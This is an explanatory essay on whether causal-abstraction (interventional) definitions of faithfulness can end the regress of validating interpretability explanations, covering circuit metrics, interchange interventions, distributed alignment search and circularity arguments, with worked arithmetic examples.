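# Can interventional definitions of faithfulness end the regress of validating explanations of neural networks?

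## Why checking an explanation of a neural network leads to a regress

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes a new list on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers produce for a particular input are called activations. A large language model has billions of weights. Nobody chose them by hand, and reading them doesn't show how the model arrives at an answer.

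Interpretability researchers try to supply that idea. Here, an explanation is a simple algorithm with named variables that a researcher claims describes how the network computes its output. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that always adds three numbers correctly. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with the last two. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They wrote out candidate algorithms that differ in which numbers the network sums first. All the candidates return the same total on every input, so nobody can tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. The number of possible candidates is also infinite, since one can always add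 useless steps to an algorithm without changing its answers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a distinction that later work keeps citing. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

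Showing that an explanation is useful does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights signal a correct answer, even though all the highlights misrepresent what the model relied on.

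Real interpretability methods also produce plausible but false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the then-standard analysis. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods return sensible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In its own demonstration, a simple classifier uses a randomised language model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, with some success, whether each sentence is positive. Part of that result disappears after an ordinary statistical correction. The harder cases are effects that look large compared with chance but are typical of a random network.

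Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot write an answer key to check explanations against. So researchers use metrics instead, but the metrics also need to be validated.

### One circuit and the standards behind it

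When GPT-2 small is given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", it continues with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published an explanation of this behavior in the form of a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces it. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The explanation gives each group of heads a role, such as copying names to the output or keeping the repeated name from being copied.

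To score a circuit, researchers overwrite the activations of everything else in the model, a procedure called ablation, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. Wang and colleagues used average activations from similar prompts, and 87 percent of the preference remained. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes that seemed just as reasonable, such as cutting connections between components instead of overwriting whole components. Some versions gave scores below zero, and others gave scores above 100 percent, which means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full network does. The version that best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it gave a typical score well over 100 percent.

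An unstable score might be tolerable if it still ranked rival explanations correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the hand-found circuit and one found by ACDC, an algorithm that prunes a network one connection at a time. On its scale, an empty circuit scores 0 and the full network scores 1.

| What replaces the rest of the network | Hand-found circuit | ACDC circuit | Closer to 1 |
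|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 0.956 | 1.167 | Hand-found |
| Activations from another prompt | 0.644 | 0.887 | ACDC |
| Learned constants | 0.906 | 0.869 | Hand-found |

Which circuit looks more faithful therefore depends on the replacement values, and choosing among those requires a further standard. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses how often a circuit gives the same answer as the whole network on fresh prompts, a standard that seems hard to dispute. The paper compares this standard with a common faithfulness score, using pairs of equally large circuits from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method, the faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that matched the network's answers less often. In a separate experiment, with rival circuits made by editing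 known ones, the choice of replacement values mattered far more. On a task about comparing years, the rate of wrong rankings was 4.4 percent with activations from other prompts and 53.4 percent with zeros.

The yardstick itself needs validation. A circuit cannot answer a prompt until someone overwrites the rest of the network, and Geng and colleagues do this with activations from other prompts, which is one of the disputed methods. As evidence for the yardstick, they report that circuits already believed to be correct do well on it. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit agrees with the full network on 99 percent of answers, but whether that circuit is correct was the original question. Their other evidence comes from ten small networks with a built-in mechanism, where the known circuits agree with the full network on 97 to 100 percent of answers.

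In the same experiment, the published circuit for completing code documentation matches its network on only 34 percent of answers. Either the circuit is a poor explanation or the measure is a poor test of it, and we can't determine which from the score alone. High agreement can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that the hand-found name circuit, with averages replacing the rest of the model, reproduces 99.5 percent of the model's correct answers but only 15.2 percent of its mistakes. The model makes so few mistakes on this task (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts) that this gap would barely affect a measure of overall agreement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's outputs without being the mechanism that produces them.

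In the validation regress, researchers check an explanation with a metric, the metric with another standard, and that standard with a further one. For the name circuit, the chain is circular, because the circuit helps to validate the standard that would validate the metric that was supposed to validate the circuit. *MechRL* (2026) shows the same circularity in practice. It tests automatically discovered circuits by counting how many components they share with circuits that people found earlier, and calls the result "ground-truth recovery". The argument is that people found the earlier circuits without using the new method's score. That independence is useful, but it doesn't make the earlier circuits correct.

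The problem predates circuit explanations. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) studied methods that mark the parts of an image a classifier relied on. One of three methods ranked best under one faithfulness metric and worst under another. Nobody can verify the explanation that a metric evaluates, so nobody can verify the resulting score either. They call this the "Challenge of Unverifiability" and propose testing whether metrics behave consistently. A score should barely change under tiny disturbances that leave the network's predictions the same, and should change a lot when someone scrambles the inputs or the network. They are clear that passing these tests shows a metric is reliable but leaves open whether it is valid, since a metric can be consistently wrong.

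Explanations that language models write in plain words have the same problem. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics gave opposite results on about 48 percent of the explanations for one set of questions, averaged over four models. Zaman and Srivastava, in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a testbed for evaluating such metrics. They edit a model so that one explanation of its answer should be faithful and another unfaithful, then check which metrics distinguish the two. The testbed is useful, but it is one more standard to validate, because it depends on the edit having changed the model's reasoning as intended.

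Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think instead that the metrics often disagree because they test different claims, which probably explains a good part of the problem. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word alone would make a model call the review positive, and an explanation names only "superb". The prediction is still positive if we delete everything except "superb", so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency. But the prediction is also still positive if we delete only "superb", so the explanation fails a test of comprehensiveness, which checks whether the prediction depended on that word. Both results are correct. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't specify what it should claim, and they think this has to be decided by how the explanation will be used.

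Shanklin and colleagues confine their argument to explanations that highlight parts of the input, but a similar argument seems to apply to circuits. If researchers propose a circuit without saying exactly what they are claiming about the network, no experiment can show that the claim is true. Jacovi and Goldberg had already raised this problem in 2020, when they asked what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes. They did not answer these questions, but called for definitions that allow degrees of faithfulness.

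### A system with nothing hidden

There is no answer key for explanations of a neural network, even though, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out, we already know every low-level causal fact about the network in an obvious sense. A researcher who has the weights can read any of them, record any activation, change either and run the network again. People who study the weather, brains or economies can't do this. The Stanford AI Lab's post presents this as something of a paradox, because someone can walk through the whole computation line by line and still be unable to answer the questions that made them want an explanation, such as whether the model is safe to deploy.

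Researchers lack a rule for reducing billions of arithmetic facts about a network to a short algorithm that a person can follow. Such a rule would distinguish a true simplification of the network from what Geiger and colleagues call a "just-so" story. More measurement will not provide it. The need for a rule has also become more practical, because explanations are getting easier to produce but not to check. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents explain 84 circuits in small constructed networks. The agents usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and more often failed later, when they had to validate them.

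### Three exits, and a question about one of them

The chain of standards might stop in three places. It could stop at human judgement, with experts agreeing that an explanation is right, but that would replace faithfulness with plausibility. It could stop at networks with a known mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making such networks by compiling a simple program into weights or by training a network to follow a chosen algorithm. These networks provide a ground truth that is independent of the metric under test, but only for themselves. Or the chain could stop at a definition of "correct explanation" whose conditions researchers can check inside the network they want to explain. The definition of a prime number works this way, since it lets us show that 91 is not prime by dividing it by 7, without an answer key. The third option, which is the subject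 from here on, rests on the hope that faithfulness can be checked in the same way.

The proposed definition relies on two ideas from the study of causes, causal models and interventions. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others. For example, a model might have two variables, the temperature of a room and the reading on a thermometer, with the rule that the reading equals the temperature. An intervention forces a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rules for the other variables unchanged. If we heat the room to 30 degrees, the reading goes to 30. If we leave the room at 20 and push the needle to 30 with a finger, the room stays at 20. These interventions show that the temperature drives the reading, which we could not learn just by watching the two numbers rise and fall together.

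A neural network is a causal model in this sense, with activations as its variables and the arithmetic of each layer as its rules, and so is an explanation of the network. Suppose someone claims that the adding network first computes the sum of its first two inputs and then adds the third. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If we go back to 1, 3 and 5 and force the intermediate sum to be 9, the explanation predicts an output of 14. To test this, we run the network on 1, 3 and 5, overwrite the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum with their values from 4, 5 and 6, and look at the output. If it is 14, the explanation has passed a test that we could not have run by only observing inputs and outputs.

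The definition requires this kind of agreement across all matching interventions. It is unclear whether a researcher can establish that agreement from the network alone, because testing for it requires first deciding which activations stand for which variable and which interventions to try. If those decisions need their own standard, the definition moves the regress to them instead of ending it.

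## Defining a correct explanation by what happens under intervention

An explanation is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two have matching results. The network is the low-level model and the explanation is the high-level model. A precise definition uses two maps and one equation to specify which interventions match and which results match.

### Two maps and one equation

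The state map, usually written $\tau$, translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the explanation. A complete state gives a value to every variable, including the inputs and the output. The map usually loses detail, because many patterns of activation can stand for the same value of a variable in the explanation.

The intervention map, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the explanation, though usually not all of them. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a simple model that keeps only each group's vote total. The map can translate an intervention that forces all 33 votes in a group, since this fixes the group's total, but not one that forces only voter 3's vote, because one vote doesn't determine a total.

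Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the complete state that the network $\mathcal{L}$ ends up in when we perform intervention $i$, and use the same notation for the explanation $\mathcal{H}$. The explanation is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the explanation and run the explanation. The two results must be equal. Running the network on an ordinary input also counts as an intervention, since it sets the input activations, so the explanation must match the network's answers on ordinary inputs too.

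*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced this requirement, and its main example is a simple model that fails it. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that adds ten units of LDL and one that adds ten units of HDL are the same intervention on the total, but they have opposite effects on the risk. No rule that computes risk from the total alone can therefore satisfy the equation, even if it fits the data from one group of patients well.

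### How the definition became stricter

Rubenstein and colleagues called their relation an exact transformation and stated it for models with random variation, so their equation compares probability distributions instead of single states. They left the choice of intervention map fairly open. The map has to reach every intervention on the simple model, and if one intervention extends another by forcing more variables, its translation has to extend the other's translation.

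Beckers and Halpern showed that this allows too much. Take two models with the same on-off variables, X and Y, where Y copies X in one model and the variables are unrelated in the other. Suppose we allow only interventions that set X in the copying model, and only interventions that set X and Y to the same value in the other. If we pair "set X to 1" with "set both to 1", each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X causes Y in only one of them.

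Beckers and Halpern fixed this by deriving the intervention map from the state map. To find the counterpart of a low-level intervention, we take all the low-level states compatible with it and translate them using the state map. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some variable S equals 9, the counterpart is "set S to 9". If the result is not a set of this kind, the intervention has no counterpart. In the copying example, the state map leaves X and Y as they are, so "set X to 1" can only translate to itself and the false match disappears. Beckers and Halpern also require the state map to reach every high-level state, so an explanation cannot contain states that correspond to nothing in the network.

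The strictest version in Beckers and Halpern's sequence is constructive abstraction. It sorts the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. Each group alone must determine the value of its high-level variable. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and conjectured that strong abstraction, a looser version without the grouping, is equivalent to it under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since given examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the grouping does seem to be a real restriction.

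Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, adopted the constructive version for neural networks, which it suits because it ties each variable of the explanation to a particular place in the network. The alignment map consists of the grouping and the rules for reading each variable's value from its group, and it determines both $\tau$ and $\omega$. Some of the freedom that Beckers and Halpern removed from the intervention map therefore remains, because we still choose the alignment map, and leaving that choice unrestricted causes its own problems.

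The general theory that interpretability researchers now cite is *Causal Abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. It leaves out probability because the networks it covers always reach the same state on the same input. In the earlier theories, an intervention replaces a variable's entire value. *Causal Abstraction* also allows changes to one part of what a group of neurons jointly encodes, provided that these changes behave like ordinary interventions. Changes to different parts must give the same result in either order, and a later change to a part must cancel any earlier change to it. This matters because a network often spreads one quantity over several neurons and stores several quantities in the same neuron.

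### A worked example with three numbers

To set a network's intermediate sum to 9 directly, we would have to know which activations represent 9 in that network, and usually nobody does. The earlier test on the inputs 1, 3 and 5 avoided this problem by copying the network's own activations for 9 from a run on 4, 5 and 6. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The input that supplies the activations is the source, and the input whose run we change is the base. In the explanation, we set the corresponding variable to the value it has on the source.

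This only makes sense if the same activations always encode the same value of the explanation's variable. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that two inputs might produce the same activations at the chosen place while the explanation gives its variable different values. If so, the abstraction fails for that alignment map.

The 2021 paper illustrates the method with the addition of three numbers. Here is a variant that is small enough to calculate by hand. The inputs are $a$, $b$ and $c$. The explanation claims that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. The network has two hidden neurons:

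$$h_1 = a + b + c \qquad h_2 = a + b - c \qquad \text{output} = h_1$$

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). On the base, $h_1$ is 6 and $h_2$ is 0. On the source, $h_1$ is 16 and $h_2$ is 2. The sum $S$ is 9 on the source, so the explanation predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12 after the swap.

| What we copy from the source | $h_1$ after the swap | $h_2$ after the swap | Output | Prediction |
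|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron $h_1$ | 16 | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| Neuron $h_2$ | 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Both neurons | 16 | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| The direction $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Each neuron holds a mixture of $a + b$ and $c$, so if we only tried whole neurons, we would conclude that this network doesn't use $a + b$. But we can separate the two. Adding the neurons gives $2(a + b)$, because $c$ cancels, and subtracting them gives $2c$. So we describe the hidden layer with two new coordinates, $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These are the same two activations measured along axes rotated by 45 degrees, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps all lengths the same.

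On the base, $u$ and $v$ are both $3\sqrt{2}$. On the source, $u$ is $9\sqrt{2}$. We replace $u$ with its source value, keep $v$, and convert back:

$$h_1 = \frac{9\sqrt{2} + 3\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2}} = 12 \qquad h_2 = \frac{9\sqrt{2} - 3\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2}} = 6$$

The output is 12, as predicted. With any base and any source, swapping $u$ makes $h_1$ equal to the source's $a + b$ plus the base's $c$, as the explanation predicts.

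A rival explanation is that the network first computes $T = b + c$ and then outputs $a + T$. It gives the same total on every input. $T$ is 12 on the source, so under this explanation, swapping in that value should produce 1 + 12 = 13, but none of the swaps in the table does.

In this network, we can rule out the possibility that we just haven't found the right direction for $T$. The bases (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give $h_1 = 6$ and $h_2 = 0$, so any swap in the hidden layer must have the same effect on both. The rival explanation predicts 13 for one and 14 for the other. No alignment map that places $T$ in this layer can satisfy both predictions, because the layer no longer distinguishes $a$ from $b$. We also can't place $T$ in the input neurons, since those already stand for the explanation's inputs. This argument would not work for a hidden layer that kept all three numbers separate.

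The choice of source also matters. The 2021 paper uses (4, 5, 6). With that source, the rival explanation would predict 1 + 11 = 12, the same output as the other explanation, so this one comparison could not have distinguished them.

Another small network in the 2021 paper shows why it isn't enough to find a quantity among the activations, since the network may not use it. Its three hidden neurons hold $a + b$, $a + b + c$ and $c$, and the output depends only on the second. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read a quantity from activations, would find $a + b$ in the first neuron with perfect accuracy. But if we overwrite that neuron with its value from the source, the output stays at 6, whereas the explanation predicts 12.

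Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a version of BERT, a real language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it to judge how two sentences are logically related, and it was right on 88 percent of test examples. Their explanation is that the model works out relations between matching phrases and combines them. Using probes, they found the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every place they looked, but using interchange interventions, they found only a few places where it affected the answer.

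### From exact agreement to a score

For a small enough network, we can check whether the equation holds in every case. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it compares two pairs of shapes. It answers "true" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. The explanation has one intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether its two shapes match. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs. There are therefore 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source when swapping one variable, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources when swapping both. Their code confirms that the equation holds in all of these cases.

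Networks that learn a difficult task from data almost never match an explanation this perfectly, so researchers need a way to measure partial agreement. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction using three things the user must supply: a measure of how similar two high-level states are, an intervention distribution from which to sample the interventions to test, and a way to summarise the results in one number, such as the average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest discrepancy instead of an average, so a single large failure is enough to produce a poor score.

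Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the most common choice in this line of work. It gives a swap 1 point if the network's output equals the explanation's prediction and 0 if it doesn't, and then takes the average:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the intervention distribution, "out" picks the output from a complete state, and the inner brackets equal 1 when the two outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the explanation give the same output.

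In the addition network, the direction $u$ has an IIA of 100 percent, but the failed alignments still score above zero. If we draw all the inputs at random from the digits 0 to 9, swapping neuron $h_1$ gives the predicted output when the base and the source have the same $c$, which is 10 percent of the time. Swapping $h_2$ never changes the output, and this is correct when the two inputs have the same $a + b$, which is 6.7 percent of the time. When the answer is true or false, a useless alignment can score about 50 percent. An IIA of 60 percent is therefore far above what a useless alignment scores in the addition network, but may be only slightly above it when the answer is true or false.

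The 2021 paper measures partial success differently. Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly, tried swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gives the predicted answer in both directions. They required at least one swap in the set to change the explanation's answer, which excludes sets where the swaps have no effect. The size of such a set is harder to compute than an average, but its meaning is clearer because the explanation passes every swap test on those inputs. An IIA of 90 percent could come from an explanation that is perfect on most inputs and fails on the rest, or from one that fails occasionally on all kinds of inputs.

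Geiger and colleagues think that the right choice among these measures "will depend on the situation". For safety reasons, we might need a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input and care less about others. This seems reasonable, but it limits what the definition can do. With a fixed alignment map and a fixed set of interventions, the exact equation either holds or doesn't. A score also depends on the user's choice of similarity measure, distribution and summary, which the definition doesn't specify.

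### Learning the alignment map

We found the direction $u$ by looking at the formulas for the two neurons, which nobody can do for a trained network with hundreds of neurons in a layer. Early work tried many groups of neurons in turn, but this is slow and can't find a quantity that is spread across neurons, as it is in the addition network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions instead.

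The user chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable of the explanation should get. DAS then looks for a rotation $R$ of that layer's activations, with the first few rotated coordinates standing for the variable. For a single variable, with $h(b)$ for the layer's activations on the base and $h(s)$ for those on the source, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h(b) + P_1\,R\,h(s)\big)$$

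The matrix $P_1$ keeps the coordinates that stand for the variable and sets the others to zero, while $P_0$ does the reverse. So we rotate both sets of activations, take the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotate back, as we did with $u$ and $v$.

To find the rotation, DAS minimises the total error over many pairs of inputs:

$$\min_R \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\text{network's output after the swap},\ \text{explanation's prediction}\big)$$

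In the experiments, the loss is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the predicted answer. This loss changes smoothly with $R$, so gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can improve the rotation step by step. Only the alignment map changes, while the network's weights and the explanation stay fixed.

For the addition network, DAS would have to find a single angle $\theta$, the angle between the direction we swap and the $h_1$ axis. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the output after the swap is

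$$6 + 10\cos^2\theta + 2\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

At 0 degrees this is 16, the result of swapping $h_1$. At 90 degrees it is 6, the result of swapping $h_2$, and at 45 degrees it is 12. An angle of about −33.7 degrees also gives 12, but it matches the prediction for this pair only by coincidence. If we change the source to (2, 2, 3), the explanation predicts 7 and that direction gives about 6.23. Only the 45-degree direction is right for every pair, so the objective has to add up the errors over many pairs.

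Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks trained to judge whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. They evaluated an explanation with one variable per pair for whether its objects match. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment for this explanation with an IIA of 100 percent. The best score from trying groups of neurons was 60 percent, so a search restricted to whole neurons missed structure that was in the network. When they replaced the learned rotation with the closest alignment that uses whole neurons, the score fell to 73 percent at best.

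One rival explanation stores which object came first in a single intermediate variable and leaves all the comparing to the end. It also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA under DAS stayed between 49 and 55 percent in all layers, which is about chance level. This is good evidence that DAS can reject a wrong explanation. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because they come from the same data on which DAS learned the rotations.

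The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which get only 50 percent of answers right. When the hidden layer was small, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose, because a large random network contains so many directions that some happen to change the output in the right way. They take the result as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. It also shows that part of a high score can come from the search, even when the alignment map can only be a rotation.

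### Agreement on outputs and agreement on states

The equation at the start of this section compares complete states, but IIA compares only outputs. The 2021 test and the DAS objective, as the researchers used them, also compare only outputs. The difference disappears if the explanation has nothing between the variable we swap and the output, but it can matter a lot in longer explanations.

Suppose that, according to an explanation, a network computes $S = a + b$, then $T = S + c$, and finally reports whether $T$ is even. After the swap from our example, $T$ should be 12 and the answer should be "even". If the activations that represent $T$ encode 14 instead, the answer is still "even", so the swap counts as a success under IIA. It fails the full definition because the translated state has the wrong value for $T$. IIA might still detect the mistake with other swaps, including swaps of $T$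 itself.

The full definition is also stricter about activations that have no translation. With interchange interventions, we learn what activations mean by seeing which inputs produce them. If a swap results in activations at the location for $T$ that no input ever produces, the state map is undefined for them, and Geiger and colleagues then treat the equation as false. IIA would still count the swap as a success if the output is correct.

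Full agreement also requires matching results under interventions on every variable, alone and in combination. In the addition network we have only tested $S$ so far. The coordinate $v$ also affects the output, so we can't put it in the leftover group and ignore it. The 2021 paper adds another intermediate variable to the explanation, which holds a copy of the third input. In our network, $v$ corresponds to that variable. If we take $v$ from the source and keep $u$, the explanation predicts 1 + 2 + 7 = 10, and the network outputs 10. If we take both from the source, the explanation predicts 16, and the network outputs 16. With the copy included, the explanation meets the full definition.

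Even then, the definition allows an explanation to be coarser than what the network stores. In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". An explanation with a variable for "the first word implies the second" reached an IIA of 100 percent in the ninth of the model's twelve layers. A further search within the directions found for that variable split them almost perfectly into two parts that hold the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98 percent. So at that layer the model seems to store the two words rather than the relation between them. The explanation isn't false, because the two words determine the relation and a state map may merge all the pairs that have the same relation. But the perfect score doesn't support the natural reading that the model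 had already worked out the relation by the ninth layer.

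## The argument that the definition ends the regress, and what it takes for granted

The case for using the interventional definition to end the validation regress has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We can measure every activation in a network exactly, set it to any value, and run the rest of the network as usual.
2. An explanation is correct if it agrees with the network under all matching interventions, and there is nothing more to its being correct.
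3. We can test for this agreement in the network itself.
4. So we can check an explanation without an external ground truth, and the regress ends.

Geiger and colleagues don't set out the argument in this form, but their general theory contains the best case for its premises.

### The best case for the argument

When a prediction about the weather fails, the theory or the thermometer may be wrong. In a network, the same input produces the same activations on every run, and overwriting a neuron changes only that neuron and whatever depends on it. Researchers therefore can't defend a wrong explanation by blaming the measurements. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's structure can be held to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification".

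The premise about correctness draws on the interventionist account of explanation that the philosopher James Woodward published in 2003. On this account, we explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if we had intervened on something else. Geiger and colleagues accept this as the right kind of explanation for many purposes in AI. If they are right, faithfulness is agreement under intervention, and a test of agreement measures it directly. A thermometer needs calibration because it measures temperature indirectly, through the height of the mercury. The only differences between what IIA measures and faithfulness would be that IIA is an average over a sample and compares only outputs.

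The definition also answers the questions that Jacovi and Goldberg left open in 2020. Under this definition, a model's reasoning process is a causal model, and two such processes match when the abstraction equation holds. The definition also helps with the disputes about circuits, where the circuit itself doesn't specify which replacement values to use. An explanation with named variables specifies, for each swap, which value the new activations should represent and what the output should then be.

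### What a definition can settle

The argument involves three separate questions: what makes an explanation correct, whether a given explanation is correct, and whether a correct explanation gives people what they want.

A definition can settle what "correct" means and still be a bad definition. Beckers and Halpern rejected an earlier one because it treated two models as equivalent when X caused Y in only one of them. They saw the problem by thinking about the example, and they could not have learned this from an experiment on a network. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) observe in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that the whole debate about abstraction has relied on intuitions about which simple models ought to count. Human judgement is therefore still needed to assess the definition, but only once for all networks. Nobody has to judge whether a particular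 explanation sounds right, which is the kind of judgement Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude.

Whether an explanation is correct depends on the network, and the definition specifies only what to look for. This is still a large improvement, because the regress arose from researchers having scores for their circuits but no statement of what the scores were supposed to estimate.

An explanation can satisfy the definition without being useful. Every network has at least two explanations that satisfy it perfectly. One is a copy of the network, with a variable for each neuron, which is too complicated to read. The other has only an input and an output, linked by a table of the network's answers, so it contains nothing about what happens inside. An explanation that people can use needs a level of detail between these two, and faithfulness alone doesn't determine which level.

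Someone who only wants to control a network may not need a faithful explanation. In activation steering, researchers change a network's behaviour by changing its activations, often by adding the same numbers every time. Geiger and colleagues point out that this can work even on activations that have the same value for every input. An interchange intervention on those activations would never change anything, so we can't learn from successful steering how the network handles different inputs. They think a successful analysis with interchange interventions brings some control over the network, but that control doesn't imply understanding.

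### Which actions count as the intervention

To test for agreement, we have to know which change to the network counts as the intervention in the explanation. An explanation of the addition network might predict what happens if we set S to 9, but no part of the network is labelled S. Jørgensen and colleagues study this problem for causal models in general, and introduce it with a dialogue between two people, Omar and Sofia.

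Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average zero, and B tends to be high when A is high. He wants to know which one causes the other, and both possibilities fit his data equally well. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep varying exactly as before.

On Omar's first attempt, B takes many values, and Sofia tells him that he hasn't set B to 5. On his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A varies as before, and Sofia says that her prediction has come true.

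Sofia accepts an attempt as the right intervention only if the result matches her prediction. Someone who believed that B causes A could do the same. From Omar's data, this person would predict that A averages 2.5 when B is set to 5, and would reject the third attempt because Omar had obviously interfered with A.

Jørgensen and colleagues call Sofia's way of reading interventions circular. It comes from applying the textbook definition of an intervention to actions in the world. An action counts as an intervention if it gives the chosen variables the chosen values, leaves the rules for all other variables unchanged, and creates no new dependencies between variables. This sounds harmless, but the rules and dependencies are those of the model that we want to test. Write $P_a$ for the data we observe after action $a$, and $P^M_d$ for the data that model $M$ predicts after intervention $d$. The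 three conditions then amount to

$$a \text{ counts as } d \iff P_a = P^M_d$$

A model passes if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions. On the circular reading, these predictions are always correct, so every model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every experiment.

Philosophers had already noticed this danger. Jørgensen and colleagues quote Woodward, who in 2023 raised "an obvious worry about circularity" that arises if an intervention must by definition leave intact the mechanism linking a variable to its effects. They also cite Michael Baumgartner and Isabelle Drouet's argument that interventionist principles alone can never justify treating something as an intervention.

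### Four reasonable conditions that lead to circularity

The problem is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four conditions that a rule for matching actions to interventions should intuitively meet:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
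- **D3.** Whether an action counts as some intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies which the model rules out doesn't count as any intervention.

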